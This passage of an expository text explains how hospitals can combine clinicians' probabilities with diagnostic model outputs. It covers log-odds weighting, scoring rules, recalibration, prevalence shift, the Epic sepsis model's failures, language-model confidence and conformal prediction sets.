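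The Leeds doctors normally supplied findings, and the team took great care over them. Hasman reports that the team checked how consistently different clinicians recorded each item and dropped those that clinicians interpreted differently. This care seems to have mattered as much as the formula. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, followed 16,737 patients at eight centres. The accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent after the system arrived. At four of the centres, some doctors received only the structured form for recording findings. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent, while doctors with both the form and the computer reached 64.8 per cent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the form alone, although the comparison was with an earlier period and other changes at the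 hospitals may have contributed.

The same trial showed how much the formula depends on the person who examines the patient, since it can't make up for a sign that the doctor missed. The computer's diagnosis was right in only 68.2 per cent of 5,739 cases, not counting those the doctor had thought too obvious to enter. Adams and colleagues point out that the doctors in their trial were more junior than the registrars who had taken part in the original Leeds study. The hospitals and patients also differed.

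General likelihoods are probably the worst thing to ask a clinician for, because they are facts about thousands of patients and hospital records contain them. But a clinician's probability for one patient can reflect things that no form records, such as how carefully the patient moves when he gets off the trolley. It also takes only a few seconds to give, whereas the desktop version of the Leeds system took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

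The disadvantage is that the clinician has already combined the evidence in her head, with the inconsistency that Meehl's followers found. One way to limit this is to ask her to judge less of the evidence. Greenes and Bynum (1986) asked internists for the pre-test probability based on the case history and, separately, for the likelihood ratio of the radiologist's report. If a model reads the X-ray, the clinician could give only the pre-test probability, as the radiologist did when she put the man with the opacity at 10 per cent from his referral letter. That keeps her evidence almost separate from the model's. But a surgeon who has examined the patient and seen his blood results can't easily say what she would have thought without the results. If the model also uses them, her estimate will overlap with the model's, and the formula has to allow for that.

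### Pooling in log odds

Suppose 10 per cent of the patients who come to a hospital with abdominal pain have appendicitis. For one young man, the model's probability is 40 per cent and the surgeon's is 30 per cent. The surgeon operates if the probability is above 50 per cent.

The obvious thing is to average the two, which gives 35 per cent. But both estimates are well above 10 per cent, and if the surgeon and the model have different reasons for suspecting appendicitis, the two together should make it more probable than either does alone. In odds, the base rate is 1 to 9. The model's 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3, six times the base rate, and the surgeon's 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7, about 3.9 times the base rate. If their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

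1/9 × 6 × 3.86 = 2.57, or a probability of 72 per cent

If they have both relied on the same blood test, this calculation counts the test twice. The usual remedy is to give each estimate a weight and to add them up on a scale of log odds, where multiplying by a likelihood ratio becomes adding a number. Write L(*p*) for the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and let *b* be the base rate, *m* the model's probability and *c* the clinician's. Then:

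L(combined) = L(*b*) + *w*ₘ × [L(*m*) − L(*b*)] + *w*꜀ × [L(*c*) − L(*b*)]

Each square bracket measures how far one party has moved from the base rate. With both weights at 1, this is the calculation for independent evidence. With weights of 0.7 for the model and 0.4 for the surgeon, it becomes:

−2.20 + 0.7 × 1.79 + 0.4 × 1.35 = −0.40, or a probability of 40 per cent

The surgeon would operate if the probability were 72 per cent but not if it were 40 per cent. The patient is the same in both calculations, so the decision depends only on how much the surgeon's evidence overlaps with the model's.

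The weighted result equals the model's own 40 per cent by coincidence, and the surgeon's estimate still affects the result. If she had said 10 per cent, it would have been 28 per cent, and if she had said 54 per cent, it would have just reached the threshold.

A hospital can learn the weights from past cases for which it has the model's and the clinician's probabilities and the final diagnosis. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights under which the recorded diagnoses are most probable. If both sets of estimates are calibrated and based on independent evidence, both weights come out near 1. If the clinician's estimates always match the model's, the method can establish only that the two weights add up to 1, because the second estimate adds no information.

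The records have to include both the clinician's and the model's estimates for the same patients because, as in the invented clinic with 115 patients, the overall accuracy of each doesn't show how their errors are related.

The formula also has to use the base rate that each estimate assumes. If 30 per cent of the patients in the model's training data had appendicitis, an output of 40 per cent raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.6, not 6.

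### When a less accurate clinician still helps

A clinician who is right less often than the model can still improve the result. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) show this in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* for a person who only names a category, such as yes or no. Their formula multiplies the model's calibrated probability for each category by the chance that the person would give the answer they gave if that category were correct.

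Suppose a surgeon detects 80 per cent of appendicitis cases and correctly rules it out in 90 per cent of other patients. If she says "yes", the odds of appendicitis are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If she says "no", they are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. If the threshold for operating is 50 per cent and her evidence is independent of the model's, her "yes" leads to an operation whenever the model's probability is above 11 per cent, and her "no" prevents one whenever it is below 82 per cent. The combined decision therefore matches hers when the model's probability is between 11 and 82 per cent, and the model's outside that range.

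For yes-or-no answers, the formula becomes a rule for whether to delegate the decision to the surgeon or the model. Even if the model is right far more often than the surgeon, she can still improve the decisions if some of its outputs fall between 11 and 82 per cent. She could not change any decision if every output were calibrated and either below 5 or above 95 per cent. A surgeon who gives a probability can change more decisions than one who says only yes or no, because an estimate of 97 per cent can outweigh a model's output that a plain "yes" could not.

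Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of images of things such as animals and vehicles, which online workers and neural networks had to identify. In one collection, the person mislabelled 4.6 per cent of the images, the model 6.1 per cent and the combination only 2.9 per cent. In the other, which used deliberately distorted images, the error rates were 10.0, 11.1 and 6.6 per cent. For one picture of a bear, the model's calibrated probability for "bear" was 78 per cent. The person had answered "dog", which lowered the probability only to 74 per cent, so the combined answer was still right.

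They also found that ten labelled images were enough to set up a combination that outperformed both the person and the model. A hospital shouldn't count on ten being enough, because their method starts from a reasonable guess about the person's accuracy and their images contained plenty of examples of the categories. Among ten patients with abdominal pain, perhaps one has appendicitis, and nobody can estimate a surgeon's sensitivity from one patient. Their formula also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the model's once the true answer is known. The dependence was weak in their two collections, but that result, like the fact-checking experiment, is a poor guide to X-rays.

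The benefit can be largest for rare diseases. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. The clinician and the model each flag 70 per cent of patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one flag is available, the probability of disease is 6.5 per cent, too low for most treatments. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, it rises to 83.1 per cent. But if both flagged the patient because of the same mark on the same X-ray, the probability would stay close to 6.5 per cent.

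### When the clinician's weight should fall to zero

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, dropped the assumption of independence. They had people and neural networks classify 4,800 images, and the people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then estimated how strongly the underlying scores of each pair of classifiers were correlated, given the true answer. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Pairs of one person and one network were therefore generally more accurate than pairs of the same kind, although two people sometimes did better than a person paired with AlexNet, a weak network.

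For a yes-or-no diagnosis, assumptions like theirs give a simple formula for the weights. Let ρ be the correlation between the clinician's and the model's errors. Let *r* be the clinician's discriminating power as a fraction of the model's, where discriminating power means how far apart a party's scores for ill and healthy patients lie, compared with the random scatter in those scores. If both are calibrated, then:

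*w*ₘ = (1 − ρ × *r*) / (1 − ρ²)

*w*꜀ = (1 − ρ / *r*) / (1 − ρ²)

The clinician's weight is zero when *r* equals ρ. The table applies the formulas to the young man with abdominal pain, for whom the model's probability was 40 per cent and the surgeon's 30.

| Correlation of errors | Clinician's discriminating power (model = 1) | Model's weight | Clinician's weight | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
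| 0 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.935 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.44 | −0.93 | 30% |

The weights of 0.7 and 0.4 in the worked example thus correspond to a surgeon who is nearly as good as the model and makes mostly the same mistakes. A surgeon with only half the model's discriminating power would still deserve some weight if the correlation were 0.4, as it was for the images, but not if it were 0.8.

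The negative weight in the last row can be explained by an error that both estimates share. Suppose a harmless fold of skin on an X-ray tends to raise both, and the clinician's estimate contains little other information. A high estimate from her is then mainly a sign that the fold has raised the model's probability too, so the formula should lower the model's probability. A hospital would need a great many cases to estimate such a weight reliably, and few clinicians would agree to work with a formula that lowered the final probability when they raised theirs. It would be more sensible to set the weight to zero and stop asking clinicians for an estimate.

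Amin and colleagues reach the same condition from a different starting point. They imagine a large pool of equally informative pieces of evidence, with the model and the clinician each using some of them. They measure overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the clinician already has. Suppose the model uses 100 pieces and the clinician uses 36, all of them among the model's 100. Her discriminating power is the square root of 36/100, or 0.6, of the model's, and the correlation between their errors is also 0.6. Her weight is therefore zero, because the model's estimate already includes everything she knows. If the model does not use 11 of her 36 pieces, perhaps because they come from feeling the patient's abdomen, the correlation falls to 0.42 and her weight rises to 0.37.

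A better model reduces her weight even if the overlap stays the same. In this last example, the clinician already has 25 per cent of the model's evidence. With an earlier version that used only 40 pieces and had the same overlap, her weight would have been 0.78. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as a model gets better at using the same sources, but changes when the model gains access to a new kind of data. A hospital that starts giving its model the referral letters should therefore expect the old weights to be wrong.

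They also show that a weak model can make a clinician's estimates worse if the clinician treats overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake they call correlation neglect. This happens when the clinician already has more than half of the model's evidence. (The section on how clinicians revise their estimates discusses how far radiologists make this mistake.) The same is true of a formula that gives both estimates a weight of 1, so automating the calculation doesn't help if the weights are wrong.

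### How to ask for the probability

The formula works only if the clinician's probability means the same thing from one patient to the next and reflects her own evidence. This requires several precautions.

The surgeon should record her estimate before she sees the model's. Suppose she would have said 10 per cent on her own, but says 30 after seeing the model's 40. The weighted formula then gives 40 per cent when it should have given 28, because it counts the model's evidence twice, once directly and once through her estimate. Learning the weights from past cases would correct for this only if every surgeon looked at the model's output every time and moved towards it by the same amount. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes independence as an idealised setting in which neither party has access to the other's output. Recording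 the estimates separately is necessary for independence but not sufficient, since both may still be based on the same X-ray.

The model's input should not include her estimate either. If the patient record contains a note saying "probably appendicitis", a language model that reads the whole record will produce a probability that partly repeats hers. The same happens less obviously if the record shows that she has ordered a scan. The hospital should give the model her findings but withhold her conclusions. Amin and colleagues suggest training models to predict what clinicians miss, which would reduce the overlap between the two estimates.

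The points on the clinician's scale need fixed meanings, because a surgeon who says "likely" may mean 55 per cent or 85. Hasman reports that when the Leeds system moved to other hospitals, doctors there interpreted some of its medical terms differently, which could make it dangerous to use. Words can still work if there are few of them and the hospital uses outcomes to find out what probability each one represents. Steyvers and colleagues handled "low", "medium" and "high" this way, and even these three levels contained enough information for a pair of people to do better than one person.

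Numerical estimates cause difficulty at the ends of the scale. An estimate of 0 or 100 per cent has infinite log odds, so with any positive weight it would determine the combined result whatever the model's output was. The scale should therefore stop short of both, perhaps at 0.1 and 99 per cent. It should also have finer steps near the bottom, because moving from 1 to 2 per cent changes the result in log odds as much as moving from 33 to 50, and a slider with steps of 5 per cent can't be used to enter such a small difference.

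If the hospital rewards accuracy, it should use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring probabilities under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and lower scores are better. For someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*:

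expected score = *p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A surgeon who believes the probability is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 30 per cent and 0.30 if she reports 60. If the penalty were instead the plain difference between the estimate and the outcome, which looks more natural, she could expect 0.42 for reporting 30 per cent and 0.30 for reporting zero. She would learn to report zero for every patient she thought more likely healthy than ill.

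Honest estimates can still be badly calibrated, so the hospital should recalibrate each contributor separately. Kerrigan and colleagues recalibrate models by dividing the log odds by a number called the temperature, which is above 1 for an overconfident model. The same correction works for people. Suppose a surgeon gives some patients a 90 per cent chance of having the disease, and 75 per cent of them have it. A temperature of 2 lowers her 90 per cent to 75 and raises her 10 per cent to 25. In Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments, combining a person's answer with an overconfident model's produced nearly as many errors as using the model alone, because the model's extreme probabilities outweighed the person's answer. An overconfident surgeon would outweigh a good model in the same way. Since a new surgeon has no record, the hospital could start with her colleagues' average correction and adjust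 it as her cases accumulate.

This method depends on recording what patients turned out to have, including those sent home. If the hospital confirms diagnoses only in the patients it operates on, it will never learn how many patients given a 20 per cent probability had appendicitis, and the weights will fit only the patients it already thought were ill. Adams and colleagues followed every patient until discharge or death. For diseases that develop more slowly, such as cancer, a hospital would have to follow patients for years or test a random sample of those below the threshold.

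Telling clinicians about the outcomes may also improve their estimates. In a later report on the Leeds trial, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of inflamed appendixes that burst before the operation fell from 36 to 4 per cent during the trial and moved back towards the old level after it closed. They suggested that the doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of communicating with the computer. If so, a hospital can't assume that the weights it measured for its surgeons during a carefully run trial will still be right afterwards.

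### Whether clinicians would exaggerate

The most serious practical objection is that clinicians will stop reporting what they believe once a formula turns their numbers into decisions. Agarwal and colleagues' worry about strategic reporting, discussed earlier with the man's X-ray, applies equally to the surgeon. She puts the probability at 30 per cent, and the formula combines this with the model's estimate to give 40 per cent, which is too low for an operation. She could get the operation approved by reporting 55 per cent instead.

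The Brier score does little to deter a surgeon from exaggerating her probability. If she believes the probability is 30% but reports 55%, she adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to her expected score, where lower is better. If the hospital reduced her bonus by £1 for every 0.01, she would expect to lose about £6. No surgeon who thought her patient's appendix might burst would be deterred by losing £6. Doctors are supposed to care about their patients, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best choice only for someone who cares about nothing but the score.

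If the surgeon accepts the weights and the threshold, she has no reason to exaggerate, because the formula's 40 per cent is a better estimate than her own and is too low to justify an operation. If she wants a different decision, she must disagree with one of them, often the threshold. She may fear a lawsuit, or the patient may have told her that he would much rather have an unnecessary operation than risk a burst appendix. If the patient has told her this, the hospital should let her enter his threshold separately. If his is 35 per cent, the formula's 40 justifies the operation and she can report her 30 honestly. This doesn't help the surgeon who fears a lawsuit, since her threshold isn't the patient's, but it does make the disagreement visible.

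She may instead think the formula gives her too little weight. The records can show whether she is right, provided her past estimates were honest. If she has been exaggerating, the records are less reliable evidence of how much weight she deserves.

Recalibration removes some kinds of exaggeration completely. If a surgeon doubles the odds for every patient, the hospital can detect this in its records and the formula can halve the odds again. Recalibration can't undo the harm if she exaggerates only for the patients she wants to operate on. Suppose she reports 60 per cent for three equal groups of patients, whose probabilities she really puts at 20, 30 and 60 per cent. If her private estimates are accurate, about 37 per cent of these patients will have appendicitis, and recalibration will lower her 60 to about 37. The third group loses most, because her estimate of 60 was accurate for them.

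Hiding the model's output until the clinician has answered also makes it harder for her to steer the result, because she can't work out which number would tip the decision. To be sure of an operation, she would have to report an extreme probability. If the model's probability turned out to be 2 per cent, she would need to have reported 99.8 per cent. With the same model output, a scale that stops at 99 per cent would limit the combined probability to 34 per cent.

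The limit would also stop a surgeon who was right, perhaps because she knew that the blood results the model used belonged to another patient. The formula therefore needs the same exception for checkable facts as in the broken-leg case. Clinicians who can overrule the formula openly have less reason to do it secretly by inflating their probabilities. But the formula is only advisory if they are allowed to overrule it without giving a checkable reason.

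It is not known how many clinicians would exaggerate, since the people who labelled images for Kerrigan and Steyvers had no reason to care whether a picture counted as a bear or a dog. A hospital could find out by collecting clinicians' estimates for some months before the formula decides anything and comparing them with later ones. For example, a surgeon might give some patients a 60 per cent chance of appendicitis. If 55 per cent of such patients had it before the formula was in force but only 35 per cent do afterwards, and her patients are otherwise much the same, she has probably begun to exaggerate.

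## When a model's probability can be trusted

Comparing predictions with outcomes can expose a surgeon's exaggeration and also shows whether a model is calibrated, but researchers often leave this comparison out. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure of performance.

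Calibration is a property of groups, not of single patients. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20 per cent probability of disease, and 200 of them have it. The model is calibrated for the group as a whole. But if half of the patients smoke, and 160 of the smokers and 40 of the non-smokers have the disease, the true rates are 32 and 8 per cent. A hospital that treats patients whose probability is above 10 per cent would treat all 500 non-smokers, although their true rate is below that threshold, and a calibration check on the whole group would not reveal the error.

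Any further fact about a patient can divide a group in this way, so a radiologist who knows that a man has no cough can be right to depart from a calibrated model. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use "strong calibration" to mean that probabilities are right for every combination of the model's own inputs, which they regard as unachievable in practice. A hospital can realistically ask that the model's probabilities match observed frequencies over the whole range, both overall and in the subgroups it has reason to worry about.

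### Measuring and repairing calibration

The main tool for checking a model's probabilities is the calibration curve. The hospital takes past patients whose diagnosis it knows, sorts them by the model's predicted probability into perhaps ten groups of equal size, and plots the share of each group who had the disease against the group's average prediction. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the model underestimates the risk.

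Van Calster and Collins give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In a later group of 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but nearly all of its calibration curve lay above the diagonal, which means that it generally underestimated the risk of cancer. Its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 women had cancer, 23 per cent more than predicted.

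Two further numbers describe the error, and both come from fitting this equation to the local patients, where L is again the log odds:

L(corrected) = *a* + *b* × L(output)

The best-fitting *b* is the calibration slope. Multiplying by *b* is equivalent to dividing by the temperature, so a slope below 1 means the outputs are too extreme. The calibration intercept is the best-fitting *a* when *b* is held at 1, and it is positive if the model underestimates risk on average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal, and an intercept of 0.81. Since e^0.81 is about 2.25, the true odds were roughly 2.25 times the model's, and an output of 10 per cent corresponded to a true risk of about 20 per cent.

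The same equation can correct the model's probabilities, a method called logistic recalibration. The hospital fits *a* and *b* to its own past patients, then applies the equation to each new output. This doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't fix poor discrimination.

Single-number summaries are easy to misread. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between the output and the observed frequency across the groups, so it doesn't show whether the model's outputs are too high or too low. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, and it also depends on the prevalence. A useless model that outputs the prevalence for every patient scores 0.25 where half the patients are ill and just under 0.05 where 5 per cent are. Brier scores from hospitals with different prevalences are therefore not comparable.

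Accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, more women crossed the 10 per cent threshold for extensive surgery, so sensitivity rose, specificity fell and accuracy got worse. A hospital that judged the recalibration by accuracy would have reversed it, because accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A 10 per cent threshold implies that missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary extensive operations. By that weighting, even the uncorrected model was worth using. It missed 20 cancers and flagged 164 benign tumours, which is equivalent to 20 × 9 + 164 = 344 unnecessary operations, whereas operating extensively on every woman would have meant 460.

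Recalibration can also make a model miss more patients. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that five New York hospitals were already using to decide which patients a dietitian should see. Its AUC was 0.81, but its outputs were too high by an average of 15 percentage points for men and 24 for women. The researchers recalibrated it on about 50,000 patients from 2021 and 2022 and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023. The average gap fell from 19 points to 1, but sensitivity fell from 75 to 35 per cent, presumably because the outputs were lower and the cut-off for flagging a patient had not been lowered to match.

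Whether that fall is a fault depends on how the cut-off was chosen. If it was chosen by weighing the harms of the two errors, the old model had been sending the dietitians too many patients. If it was chosen because it caught three-quarters of the malnourished, it should have been lowered along with the model's probabilities. A single correction adjusts everyone's odds by the same rule, so it leaves most of the difference between men and women in place. Closing that gap takes a separate correction for each sex.

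### When the disease is rarer

Even a well-designed model can need repair because of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or conditions a model was built on and those it is used on. If the only difference is how many patients have the disease, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

corrected odds = output odds × (local prevalence odds / original prevalence odds)

Suppose developers built a model at a hospital where 30 per cent of patients had the disease, and it gives a 60 per cent probability of disease for a patient at a clinic where 5 per cent have it. The model's probability is equivalent to odds of 1.5. The prevalence odds are 0.053 at the clinic and 0.429 at the hospital. Correcting for the clinic's lower prevalence gives odds of 1.5 × 0.053 / 0.429 = 0.18, or a probability of about 16 per cent.

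The figure falls so far because illness is much less common at the clinic. Of 1,000 patients at the hospital, 300 are ill and 700 are not. Suppose 30 of the ill (10 per cent) and 20 of the healthy (2.9 per cent) have findings like this patient's. Then 30 of the 50 patients with these findings, or 60 per cent, are ill. Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 50 are ill and 950 are not. The same percentages give 5 ill and 27 healthy patients with these findings, so 5 out of 32, or 16 per cent, are ill.

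This correction works only if the findings are as common at the clinic as at the hospital, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The clinic may see the disease earlier, when fewer patients show the typical signs. If only 4 per cent of its patients with the disease have the findings, the group with the findings includes 2 patients with the disease and 27 without it, and the true probability is 7 per cent. The findings may also be rarer among the clinic's patients without the disease, because many such patients at the hospital have another illness that looks similar. If only 1 per cent of the clinic's patients without the disease have the findings, the probability is 34 per cent. The corrected 16 per cent could therefore be far too high or far too low, and a clinician could not tell from the calculation.

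Something like this happened in Innsbruck with a model for narrowed coronary arteries, which Van Calster and colleagues described in 2019. The disease was present in 31 per cent of the patients used to develop the model and 44 per cent of those in Innsbruck, so the prevalence formula would have multiplied the odds by 1.75. But the model already overestimated the risk there. Its intercept was −1.04, which meant the odds needed dividing by about 2.8, and applying the formula would have left them about five times too high. The slope of 0.63 was also wrong, and researchers eventually re-estimated the weight of every predictor on local patients. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* recommends considering this when the predictors' effects differ between the two places, because adjusting the intercept and slope is then not enough.

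Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives a way to notice when patients at a new clinic differ in more than how many of them are ill. A diagnostic model infers a cause, the disease, from its effects. If only the number of ill patients changes, the AUC should stay the same, because it compares ill patients with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. A different AUC at the new clinic is therefore a sign that the patients differ in some other way. For prognosis, which runs from causes to effects, van Amsterdam expects the reverse, with calibration holding and the AUC changing. The argument is mostly theoretical for diagnosis, since only 11 of the 342 models in the accompanying survey were diagnostic.

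Correcting a model's probabilities for a change in prevalence works well when each disease looks the same in the new setting. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained models for 30 medical imaging tasks and tested them on sets in which some diagnoses were up to ten times as common as others. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalences kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the estimate was slightly off, and reduced the penalty assigned to wrong decisions by a quarter on average. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same images, one mentioned recalibration. But the researchers changed the prevalences by drawing different numbers of images from the same collections, so the diseases were bound to look the same. They advise also checking the model on real local data. A hospital that has such data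 can use it to recalibrate the model directly, so the prevalence formula is most useful in the first months, before enough data has been collected.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of a deployed model was in predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores every inpatient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7 per cent involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About 12 per cent of alerts were correct. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model did flag,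 only 183 had not received timely antibiotics.

Part of the dispute that followed was about what counts as sepsis, which matters because a model calibrated for one definition of a disease can be useless for another. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which they considered too imprecise to matter to patients.

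*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge included, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, much of its apparent accuracy came from clinicians who already suspected an infection. Combining its score with the clinician's own probability would have counted the clinician's suspicion twice.

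*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results came out, and released it in August 2022 with a new definition of sepsis that follows the international consensus. Hospitals can tune the new version on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. For each system, the study found the cutoff score that would catch 60 per cent of patients with sepsis.

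| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and counting only scores from before clinicians recognised the sepsis lowered its AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. But the same score still means different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

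The model did worst at the two hospitals that take the most complicated patients. The table leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all patients with sepsis, and the hospital has no usable estimate for them.

A score can also correspond to more than one probability. The last column gives the chance that a patient whose score ever crosses the cut-off will develop sepsis during their stay. Only 2 to 4 per cent of the individual scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within four hours. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics now and a manager deciding whom to put on a watch list need different figures, so a hospital has to specify the event and the period before it can check whether a probability is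 right.

Despite the 2021 results, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

### How sure a language model is

Sepsis models output a number by design, but a language model produces text, and there are at least three ways to get a figure for its confidence. Suppose someone gives it the case of the man with the opacity on his X-ray and it answers "pneumonia". If asked how sure it is, it may write "80 per cent". It generates this stated confidence in the same way as any other text. The model also computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and it may have given "pneumonia" a probability of 97 per cent. Finally, because the model picks tokens with some randomness, asking it the same question ten times might produce "pneumonia" in nine of the answers.

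The token probability of a diagnosis measures how strongly the preceding text leads to that word. If the model has written a paragraph arguing for pneumonia, it will give the word "pneumonia" a probability near 100%, whether or not the argument is sound. Agreement among repeated answers measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Only a comparison with correct diagnoses can show whether any of these figures is calibrated.

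All three also concern the leading answer, but the radiologist considering a CT scan needs the probability of cancer. If the model is 80 per cent confident in pneumonia, the probability of cancer could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, that range doesn't settle whether to scan. It would be better to ask the model for a probability for each disease and check those.

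Most measurements of stated confidence use examination questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.060, which means that its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 6 percentage points on average. GPT-5 followed at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest ECE, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 gave the second-highest share of correct answers (90.4 per cent) but came fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The average ECE for each specialty ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions per specialty, some of that difference is probably due to chance.

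*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence on 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Token probability did somewhat better, with a lower Brier score for every model, though for GPT-4o the scores were close (0.09 against 0.10). All the models tended to be overconfident, and the small ones were the worst. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers to keep patient data on site should therefore be especially wary of the model's confidence.

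*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* (2026) tested two newer models on a real diagnostic task, choosing between four diagnoses in 200 cases involving blistering diseases of the mouth. For the leading diagnosis, Claude Opus 4.7 had a much higher ECE than Gemini Pro 3 (0.25 against 0.08), but their Brier scores were almost the same (0.104 and 0.109). This is probably because Claude's probabilities, though further from the true frequencies, better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, Claude would gain much more from recalibration than Gemini would, and could turn out to be the more useful model despite its worse ECE.

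Evidence on agreement among repeated answers is thinner. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026) asked models to work out from written descriptions where in the brain a patient's seizures began. The researchers calculated confidence from how a model distributed likelihood across the possible locations, with 0 for an even spread and 1 for everything on one location. Prompting that pooled repeated answers raised this confidence by 35 per cent compared with a plain question, and adding worked examples by an epilepsy specialist raised it by 21 per cent. High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Because confidence changed with the prompt even though the patients' descriptions stayed the same, a confidence figure can be interpreted only in relation to the prompt that produced it.

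The worst results come from explaining radiology reports to patients, a task that does not require diagnosis. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), the models' stated certainty correlated with accuracy at 0.12 at most, and they presented 88 per cent of their most serious errors with high confidence. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

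All these models have since been superseded, and calibration measured on one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next. The practical approach is to treat a language model's confidence as a raw score, like ADNEX's output. The hospital fixes the version and the prompt, collects the model's probability estimates for a few hundred local patients, and fits *a* and *b*.

### Sets of diagnoses with a guaranteed error rate

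Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of diagnoses that contains the right one at a rate the hospital chooses, such as 90 per cent, even if the probabilities themselves are badly calibrated. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (2026), a study of coronary disease, describes the usual construction:

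1. Take past patients whom the developers did not use to train the model. For each one, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Rank the scores and find the one that corresponds to the chosen rate. With 99 patients and a rate of 90 per cent, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose own score is no higher than that.

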